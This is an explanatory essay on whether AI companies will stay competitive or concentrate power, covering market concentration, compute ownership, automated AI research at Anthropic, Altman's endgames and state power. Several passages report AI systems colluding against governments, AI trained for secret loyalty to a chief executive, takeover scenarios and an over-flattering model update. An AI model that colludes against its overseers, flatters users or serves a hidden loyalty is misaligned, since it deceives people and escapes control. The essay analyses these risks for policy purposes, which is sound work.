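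## The view that competition keeps AI companies in check

Rivalry may stop technology owners from ruling together and limit what each can do to everyone else. A company that raises its prices or lets its product get worse will lose customers to its rivals. On this view, the owners of AI companies may be very rich, but they can't dictate terms to people who can easily leave. However, the competition may not last, because AI has some of the features that turned railways and telephone networks into monopolies.

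### Why AI looks like a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, this means that for any way of splitting Q into Q₁ and Q₂ between two firms,

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a ping-pong ball factory large enough to supply the whole world. Once the factory exists, each extra ball costs very little to make. If another firm builds a second factory, the two firms will undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of making one more ball, and neither will earn back what it spent on its factory. Investors expect this, so nobody builds the second factory, and the first owner can charge high prices.

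Training an AI model is a large upfront cost, like building a factory. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, but answering one more question with it cost very little. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued on these grounds that AI may be a natural monopoly. They also argue that a popular product gives its developer more data to train on, which improves the product and attracts more users, until a small early lead grows too large for anyone to close. They want the government to act before that happens, for example by regulating AI companies' prices or funding competitors.

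### Why Goldstein and Salib disagree

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, reply that a fixed cost is only high or low relative to the size of the market. If the world wants more ping-pong balls than one factory can make, there is room for a second. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the yearly cost of running OpenAI's models for its users at about $5 billion, against revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. With numbers like these, the cost of training shouldn't keep competitors out.

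This comparison probably understates the fixed costs, since it includes one training run but not the experiments needed before it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and serving users in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If the 2025 budget was split the same way, research took about $8 billion, which is a lot for a company with $13 billion in revenue. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers lose money and attribute this mainly to investment in research and growth. But a developer that stopped investing would soon fall behind, so this spending isn't really optional.

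Their stronger argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million would after two years cost

$100 million × 2^(−24/8) = $12.5 million

The Chinese developer DeepSeek did even better with V3, released in late 2024, which was well ahead of GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train. Critics pointed out that this figure leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that the figure for GPT-4 leaves out research too, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's methods. They argue that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months, the first railway company on a route would soon have had competitors.

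Followers also benefit because adding computing power improves a model only slowly. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later one of Anthropic's founders, and his colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would therefore have an error only about 12 per cent higher. A model with that error is good enough for summarising emails, but a bank looking for flaws in its security before criminals find them will probably pay for the best model available.

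Goldstein and Salib think the feedback loop through user data is weak. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This requires good practice problems and virtual environments, and users contribute little to either. Training too much on users' reactions can also do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. This is a good reply to the argument about users, but practice environments are expensive to build and cheap to reuse, so they add to the fixed costs.

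The market so far has behaved much as Goldstein and Salib would expect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each plausibly had the best model at some point in the past few years. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) for its o3 model, but $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, when it had more money and computers than almost anyone, yet two start-ups overtook it. Customers also want different things, and someone who prefers Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics may keep paying for both.

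Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which AI companies become enormous even though competition stays strong. In 2045 the world economy is about six times its present size, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 per cent, about what American grocery shops earn, so each makes $100 billion, roughly what Apple or Google makes now. Investors do badly and wealth inequality falls. Goldstein and Salib still call these companies "immensely powerful", since together they have automated about 6 per cent of the world economy. Their owners would have smaller fortunes to defend, in Jeffrey Winters's sense, but people would depend on the companies' systems more than ever.

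### Why they would leave the market alone

Governments have traditionally dealt with a natural monopoly by accepting a single supplier and regulating its prices and quality, as many do with electricity networks. Goldstein and Salib think this would be a disaster for AI, because the regulator would have to specify in advance what a good product is, when even leading researchers disagree about which methods will work. They think it is better to let many companies make large bets, although most of the bets will fail.

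Goldstein and Salib also think some market power is useful. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, developed a model in which firms innovate to take the market from whoever leads it. A firm needs enough competition to push it to improve and enough profit to make improving worthwhile. Patents apply the same idea by giving an inventor a temporary monopoly. In AI, about four companies at the frontier can charge extra for their newest models until cheaper ones catch up a few months later. Goldstein and Salib think this may be close to the ideal amount of market power. If a regulator forced prices down now, customers might end up with worse or more expensive models in the long run, because the companies would have less reason to invest.

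The same reasoning can count against breaking up AI companies, a remedy that Goldstein and Salib don't discuss. If a court split a leading developer in two, each half might train a weaker model, or both might pay for nearly identical training runs and pass the cost on to customers. But break-ups are meant to increase competition, and Goldstein and Salib say that remedies with that aim fit their analysis better than price regulation does. So their essay gives a reason to be careful with break-ups, but not a general case against them.

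### Why Korinek and Vipra expect concentration

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra, a technology policy researcher, revised their view of the AI market as it changed. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), they saw OpenAI as the clear leader and expected the market for the best models to tend towards natural monopoly. They thought the government might have to regulate the leading companies like public utilities. A year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4 and called the competition fierce.

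They measured how close the leaders were with a rating system borrowed from chess, in which users see two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. If one model's rating is Δ points above another's, the probability that users prefer its answer is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In November 2024, OpenAI's best model was rated 37 points above Google's, which means it would be expected to win only 55 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

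Korinek and Vipra still saw forces that could end this competition. One is economies of scale, because a developer's cost per customer falls as it spreads the cost of training over more customers. Another is economies of scope. The same model can plan holidays, check code and give health advice, so a developer that has paid for training can enter each new line of business cheaply, while a specialist has to earn back its costs from one. Spending on computing for the leading models has also roughly tripled every year. At that pace, a market of fixed size could support fewer and fewer developers. But the market for AI is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether spending or the market will grow faster.

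The two pairs of researchers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both think the outcome depends on the ratio of the cost of staying at the frontier to what customers will pay, and they mostly disagree about whether it will rise or fall. They also agree that user data isn't the main source of better models.

Goldstein and Salib treat low prices as evidence of a healthy market, but Korinek and Vipra point to the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those companies competed fiercely and lost money for years, each hoping to be among the few survivors, which went on to earn monopoly profits. If AI companies and their investors are making the same bet, today's prices are a poor guide to prices after some of them give up. People's tendency to stay with the system they are used to would then protect the survivors. Korinek and Vipra add that a company with better AI may do faster research,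 which could let it pull ahead of the others.

Korinek and Vipra's other main concern is vertical integration, where one company owns successive stages of production. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, rents out computing power, trains models and builds them into its email and office software. Such a company can favour its own products or withhold something its competitors need. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing its own models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to strangle OpenAI. Microsoft didn't do so, and Epoch AI now lists Oracle and CoreWeave alongside it as OpenAI's main suppliers.

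Large companies can also absorb a competitor without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. But vertical integration can also lower costs, since a company that makes its own chips avoids paying a chip maker's profit margin and can pass the saving on. Goldstein and Salib otherwise leave vertical integration out to focus on the market for models, but they note that Google's chips challenge Nvidia, which had almost no competition before.

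### Counting developers, models and users

Judged by market share, the market for models looks very competitive. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, for the stages that lead from raw materials to a finished AI model. The stages nearest the customer are well below 1,800, the level above which American regulators consider a market highly concentrated, and most earlier stages are far above it.

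| Stage | What the figure counts | Largest share | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models, by developer | Frontier models released in 2025 | Not given | About 490 |
| Models, by use | Activity on one platform, July 2026 | 19% (one provider) | 1,149 |
| Cloud computing | Spending on cloud infrastructure, 2025 | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Market share, 2025 | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
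| High-bandwidth memory | Market share, 2025 | About 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| AI chips | Market share, 2025 | About 86% (Nvidia) | At least 7,400 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Market share, 2025 | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | Makers of the machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

The figure for AI chips is simply 86 squared, since Akimitsu gives only Nvidia's share.

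An index of 490 is about what 20 equal developers would produce. But it is calculated from each developer's share of the *number of models released*, so a small free model that few people use counts as much as the one behind ChatGPT. Suppose 20 developers release five models each. Each has 5 per cent of the models, and the index is 20 × 5² = 500. If one of them earns 60 per cent of the revenue, another earns 25 per cent, and the other 18 share the rest equally, an index based on revenue would be over 4,200 for the same companies. A developer that puts all its money into one very large model would also have a smaller share of the count than one that releases ten small models.

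The index for use is better, but it covers only OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one connection. People who sign up for such a service probably like to switch between models. The index also excludes everyone who uses ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app.

Shares of spending would be more informative, but the ones Korinek and Vipra give are for the end of 2023, when OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI and Microsoft had 30 per cent. If we treat them as separate companies, they contribute 39² + 30² = 2,421 points to the index. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one supplier raises their contribution to 69² = 4,761. The market has changed a great deal since then. By March 2026 OpenAI was taking in more than $25 billion a year and Anthropic was closing the gap, according to a news report that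 Goldstein and Salib cite.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports mixed evidence in *Artificial Intelligence markets*. It counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Over the same period, the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453, and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent. Yet the OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic". At any given time, only a few of the 47 developers offer the best quality available at their price. That group has grown from two developers to eight in three years, and its members usually stay in it for only a few months. Falling prices don't always mean smaller bills, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than chatbots do.

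The development of frontier models is much more concentrated by country than by company. Akimitsu's index of frontier models by the developer's country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, which is more concentrated than an even split between two countries. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released by July, so it could change a lot by the end of the year. In all of 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones released 68, and those shares alone give an index of about 4,000. Buyers have many companies to choose from, but nearly all of those companies are subject to either the Chinese or the American government.

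### Who owns the cloud, the chips and the factories

The 63 per cent in the table is the share of business spending on cloud infrastructure that goes to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives their shares as 29, 20 and 13 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. The squares of these shares add up to Akimitsu's 1,410. He leaves out the smaller providers, so the true index is somewhat higher. The spending also covers ordinary services such as website hosting, so it is only a rough guide to AI. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts the three companies at 67 per cent, and the OECD cites 74 per cent for 2023, but these counts may use different definitions of the market, so they aren't reliable evidence of a trend.

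Ownership of AI chips is a more direct measure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most, thanks to the chips it designs itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest American owners. Even so, Chinese developers released more frontier models in 2025 than American developers did. The concentration may well increase, since the OECD expects the five largest American technology companies to invest $660 billion in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025.

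The companies that own computing power aren't always the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly all of what they need. Epoch AI estimated how much each of five leading developers used in December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Developer | Best estimate | Likely range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
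| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

If these five were the whole market, the best estimates would give an index of about 2,200, more than four times the index for released models. But Epoch AI thinks they probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power between them. A new competitor could still rent a good deal of capacity, if it had the money and the owners were willing.

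Further back in the supply chain, the choice of suppliers narrows to one or two. Nvidia sells most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the packaging that joins a chip to its memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Even Nvidia depends to some extent on its customers, four or five of which account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

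A monopolist of a cheap input can't do much harm by raising its price. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in its price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. For gallium θ is close to zero, so even a very large price rise would hardly affect the cost of a chip. The danger is that the supplier will refuse to sell, as China did when it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry.

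His figures also show that market concentration is a poor guide to the kind of personal power that worries Julie Cohen. TSMC and ASML have no controlling owner, and Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, owns less than 4 per cent of the company. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, but Meta is one of several companies in the most competitive part of the chain.

### How far open-weight models limit the leaders

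The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Such models limit what AI companies can charge, since few customers will pay much for something that a free model does equally well. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the leading companies can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do yet. They estimate that open-weight models are about six months behind the leading models.

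Programmers use these models heavily. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models had about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter, and models from American developers had about 33 per cent. The Chinese models' share of revenue is probably much lower. If the American models cost ten times as much per unit of use, for example, the Chinese models would earn only a sixth of the revenue.

Apart from any effect on price, open-weight models also weaken the leaders by making customers less dependent on them. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry that the developer will cut it off, change how the model behaves or start reading its data. In Max Weber's terms, the developer has lost the means to impose its will on that customer. If good open-weight models existed for every purpose, developers would have much less power over their users, even if there were only a few developers.

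However, the hospital still needs chips, and it will probably rent them from one of the companies that own most of them. It also depends on someone choosing to publish the next model. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising and had started too late to compete at the frontier. Meta could stop giving its models away if its position improved. Llama's licence also excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept the models from rival social networks. Governments may also restrict the release of very capable models if they become too dangerous.

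The six-month lag matters most to customers who compete with each other. The OECD warns that developers can limit their best models to selected customers. A bank or security company that gets such a model first can gain an advantage over its rivals, and a free model of the same quality six months later may come too late to help the rivals.

### What antitrust law can reach

Under American antitrust law, a company may have a monopoly if it won its customers with a better product. It breaks the law if it gets or keeps the monopoly by shutting out competitors, for example by making customers promise not to buy from anyone else. The law also lets the government block mergers that would reduce competition and forbids competitors to agree on prices.

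These powers cover many of Korinek and Vipra's concerns. Regulators could examine deals like Microsoft's with Inflection, or stop a cloud company from withholding computing power from a developer that competes with its own models. Korinek and Vipra also suggest new rules that would make developers serve all customers on equal terms and make it easier to switch between models. The European Union already has similar rules for "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms, but they apply only after a company has met the criteria for three years. In AI, the lead can change several times in that period. Korinek and Vipra also warn that more competition may lead developers in a close race to cut corners on safety.

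Akimitsu thinks the law can do the least in the most concentrated markets. A regulator can block a merger between two cloud companies, but it can't create a second ASML or demand documents from a refinery that answers to the Chinese government. In those markets, governments use export controls and subsidies instead.

The larger limit is that oligarchy concerns who rules, and most of the ways rich people influence a government don't depend on market share. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, warns that dominant AI companies could become powerful enough to shape regulation for their own benefit. Antitrust law can make this harder by reducing their profits, but it doesn't stop the owner of a company with many competitors from shaping regulation too. Elon Musk's AI business had the least computing power of the five in Epoch's estimates, yet he has had more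 direct authority over the federal government than any of his rivals.

Competition also protects only the people who can take their business elsewhere. If a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, the bank can switch to another developer, but the applicant can't choose which model the bank uses. Goldstein and Salib don't claim that competition solves problems like this. They want more public control over AI companies' decisions, especially those that could put people out of work or harm them on a large scale, and they expect ordinary regulation and taxes to help more than antitrust law.

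## The view that one company will pull ahead of the others

Competition limits AI companies only while several of them can keep up with the best. Some researchers expect today's close race to end because AI is starting to do AI research, and whichever company is ahead when that research speeds up could leave the rest far behind. The other companies' owners would still be rich, but they could no longer match the leader.

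Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, makes this argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026). She begins by arguing that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and repair flaws in their programs, because AI systems can now discover so many. Auditors may need it to catch very fast and subtle fraud, and eventually every army will need it to defend against other armies' AI.

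Using AI to defend against AI works while the defender's system is about as good as the attacker's. At the moment it usually is, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. Cotra thinks this could change around when AI systems match people at AI research. Each improvement would then bring the next one sooner, and a lead of a few months could be enough to build systems vastly better than anybody else's. If Anthropic were the leader, the only AI good enough to protect people from its model, Claude, would be Claude itself.

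The leading company could gain power over governments in two ways. It could sell them its AI, so that the police and the armed forces came to depend on it. If the company had trained the AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of agents working for an outsider. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it as a huge workforce to design weapons that would threaten even the American military.

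Cotra also describes a danger that could arise even if no single company pulls ahead. Companies train their AI systems in similar ways, so the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces might both develop goals of their own and cooperate against both governments. Counting rival companies or states would then overstate how many independent centres of power there are.

### What a three-month lead is worth

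If ability doubles every *d* months, a company that is *t* months ahead is ahead by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

METR's best-known measure of ability is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, it doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for the best public models. At that pace, a company three months behind the leader has a model that can handle tasks of about 15 hours. Many customers would accept that for a lower price. With faster doubling, the same three months make a very different gap:

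| Ability doubles every | Three-month lead | Rival's time horizon if the leader's is 27 hours | Six-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 15 hours | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 3.4 hours | 64 times |
| Half a month | 64 times | 25 minutes | 4,096 times |

(Doubling every 14 days exactly would make the three-month lead about 90 times, because three months contain six and a half fortnights.)

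The last column is relevant to open-weight models, which Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib estimate are about six months behind the leaders. If progress sped up this much, free models would stop limiting what the leader can charge well before its closest competitor stopped doing so.

The formula assumes smooth exponential growth, with the rival following the same path a few months later. In practice, a company can get stuck or find a method that the others miss. The formula also assumes that the rival doesn't steal or copy the leader's methods, which could let it skip months of work.

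The assumption I find hardest to defend on the evidence would be that a gap in ability is an equal gap in power.

Task length is only an indirect measure of ability. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI has steps of equal size, so a small rise in a score can hide a large change in what a model can do, or the reverse. A model that can work for 27 hours is plainly more useful than one that can work for 25 minutes, but it is much less clear that a model able to do five years' work would defeat one able to do a month's, even though the ratio is about the same. A defender that has repaired the worst flaws in its systems may also need less ability than an attacker.

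### METR's evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

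METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. AI systems still can't make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

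Outsiders can check only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

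A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra treats progress as the product of two things, more computing power for training and better methods. Suppose that computing power supplied a fraction *s* of earlier progress and still grows at the same rate. For total progress to double, methods must improve faster by a factor of

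(2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

This is 2.5 if *s* is a third and 3 if it is a half, which matches Cotra's estimate. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up is uncertain. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of each, so labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

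This is good evidence that the feedback loop has started, but weaker evidence that any company is pulling ahead, since METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past. TechRadar reports that OpenAI also wants to build an automated AI researcher. If all the leading companies speed up together, they could stay the same number of months apart.

The gap would grow much faster if only the leader sped up. Suppose two companies start three months apart, both doubling every 3.6 months, and the leader then begins to double every 1.8 months. A year later, the leader is ahead by a factor of 18, and its rival needs another 15 months to reach the level the leader has at that point. Only similar data from several companies could show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

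Money could also widen a lead. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and OpenAI's three- or fourfold. If two companies with equal revenue grew at those rates for a year, the faster-growing one would have about three times as much to spend on chips. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can sustain its growth rate.

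### Altman's three endgames

Sam Altman has discussed domination by a single developer with OpenAI's staff. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that he had told them about three proposals for developing AI safely. In the first, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would enforce safety standards on every developer. In the second, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the main AI companies would merge or pool their work in an organisation like the physics laboratory CERN, and that organisation would supply new models to the countries taking part.

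Sam Altman named the third of his AI endgames after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. In this scenario, the first developer whose AI can improve itself becomes overwhelmingly rich and uses its wealth to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that its rivals need. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible."

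According to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* ("Altman sets out three endgames for AI"), Altman prefers the first endgame and said he included the third only for completeness. Some employees heard the third as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its leading figures. The remarks are therefore poor evidence of what any company plans to do, but they show that a chief executive with extensive inside knowledge thinks the outcome worth discussing.

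Only the first endgame clearly leaves rival developers in place, although a body that could enforce its rules on everyone might itself be a singleton in Nick Bostrom's sense. The second ends the rivalry by agreement and the third by force. Altman admitted that the first two would take large-scale coordination among companies or governments, and that OpenAI couldn't risk giving ground in the meantime. Each company can sincerely prefer a shared arrangement and still race to be first in case they never reach one.

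### What could keep the rivals close

Limited computing power is probably the main obstacle to one company pulling far ahead. In Cotra's model, a hundredfold speed-up in research labour makes methods improve only ten times as fast if the computing power for experiments stays the same. A rival with four times the computing power for experiments could cancel out a fourfold advantage in labour. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had more computing power than Anthropic in December 2025, so a company that led in automating research would not necessarily have the most computing power.

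Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest version of this objection, that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in computing power. But shortages could still appear later, and some new methods may work only in much larger training runs. He calls a runaway loop "far from inevitable".

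Even without one, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. If today's doubling time of 3.6 months shortened by that much, a three-month lead would be worth a factor of between 3 and 6. This is a large commercial advantage, but far below the factor of 64 in the extreme case. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, are more confident that progress will keep accelerating. They expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers working without AI.

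The loop could also slow at tasks that are hard to grade. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing which research to pursue takes similar judgment, and faster programming will help less if people still have to make those choices.

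Rivals can also copy the leader. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted material to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that its methods would be useful to its rivals. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Job changes may spread less knowledge as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will know how the newest methods work.

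Even a very capable AI can't produce a weapon or a chip without factories. OpenAI and Anthropic would still depend on cloud companies and on suppliers such as Nvidia and ASML, any of which could refuse to deal with a developer that threatened them. A developer that set out to destroy its rivals' chips would be attacking some of the world's richest companies and the Chinese state. Slow production protects much less against cyberattacks, fraud and propaganda, which need only computers that the leader already has.

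Rivals and governments may also act before the lead becomes decisive. One reader of Cotra's essay, who writes as Linch, thinks governments are much more likely to take partial or full control of AI companies than to be overpowered by one. But rivals and governments have to notice the lead in time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and that the acceleration shows up only when those models are counted. Outsiders who see only public releases could therefore think the race is close after one company has pulled far ahead.

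### Cotra's remedies

Cotra sees two problems with keeping several companies at the same level so that none pulls ahead. It is hard to engineer, and a tighter race leaves companies less time to make their systems safe. The lead that makes one company dangerous to everyone else also gives it time to be careful. A company three months ahead can spend three months on testing and still be first, while one with a rival right behind it loses its place if it stops for a week.

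A shared limit on AI capability might avoid this trade-off. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). If the leader had to wait at each step, its rivals could catch up without anyone skimping on safeguards. The proposal would also suit any company that expected to come second, and it fails if one developer secretly ignores the limits.

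Cotra is more interested in two other rules. One would make companies offer for sale any model they use internally. This would prevent a company from keeping a superhuman workforce to itself and let governments and rivals see how good the best models are. It might also slow the leader down, because a company couldn't use a model in its own research until the model was safe enough to sell.

But access to the same model doesn't give everyone the same power. Wildeford estimates that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. A developer could also set a price that hardly anyone can pay, unless the rule covered prices too. Some models, such as one that can break into most computer systems, may be too dangerous to sell to everyone. More seriously, the rule doesn't stop buyers from becoming dependent on the leader. If every army bought the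 leader's AI, the leader would have more influence over armies than before.

To address that problem, the second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training in a different loyalty. A model trained this way would refuse to help its maker stage a coup, even if the armed forces had no other supplier. Both rules are needed because the first covers a company that hoards its AI and the second covers one that sells it to everyone.

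Obedience to the law is a weaker protection against slower ways of gaining power. A company can lawfully grow enormously rich, lobby for laws that suit it and refuse to serve its critics. A model sold in many countries would also need a rule for which country's law to follow. And if a government changed the law to give itself unlimited power, a model that always obeyed the law would help it.

Cotra says that both rules need a third party to check compliance, and METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how hard that is. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but could redact any non-public information on its own authority. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also acknowledged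 that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Outside checks can still catch what a company plays down. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are now setting up a joint standards authority that would support independent evaluators inside each company. 龙 reports that the companies still disagree about whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to others.

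## The view that governments will hold the decisive power

Some researchers conclude that AI companies look like centres of power only until a state decides to act against them. A government can search a company's offices, tax its profits, forbid the sale of a model and put the chief executive on trial, all without the company's permission. Outside evaluators such as METR can work inside a company only while it lets them in.

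Max Weber defined the state as the organisation that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. AI companies have no such monopoly. The state can arrest their researchers, and their models run in data centres too large to hide or move. American law also gives the president unusual authority over private firms. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, for instance, he can make a company fill the government's orders before anyone else's.

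Others think power is moving from governments to companies. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned the General Assembly of "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few companies and individuals (Hendrix 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). AI executives had sat among the heads of government at the G7 summit that June, with Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis on either side of President Trump and Dario Amodei next to President Macron (Sitaraman 2026, *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*). Mike Allen of Axios wrote that the executives were "treated like heads of nation-states themselves".

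The seating plan shows that governments want something from these men, but it is weak evidence that the men can defy a government. When Amodei sat beside Macron, his company had just withdrawn its two best models because Trump's administration ordered it to.

### A forecast of who would take control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an essay by an author who writes as nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. It appeared in November in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

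This figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, arrives this century. It also assumes that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold would add only 0.5 × 23, or about 11.5 percentage points, to their overall estimate of the danger. The figure excludes worlds in which AI systems pursue goals of their own, which are a separate problem.

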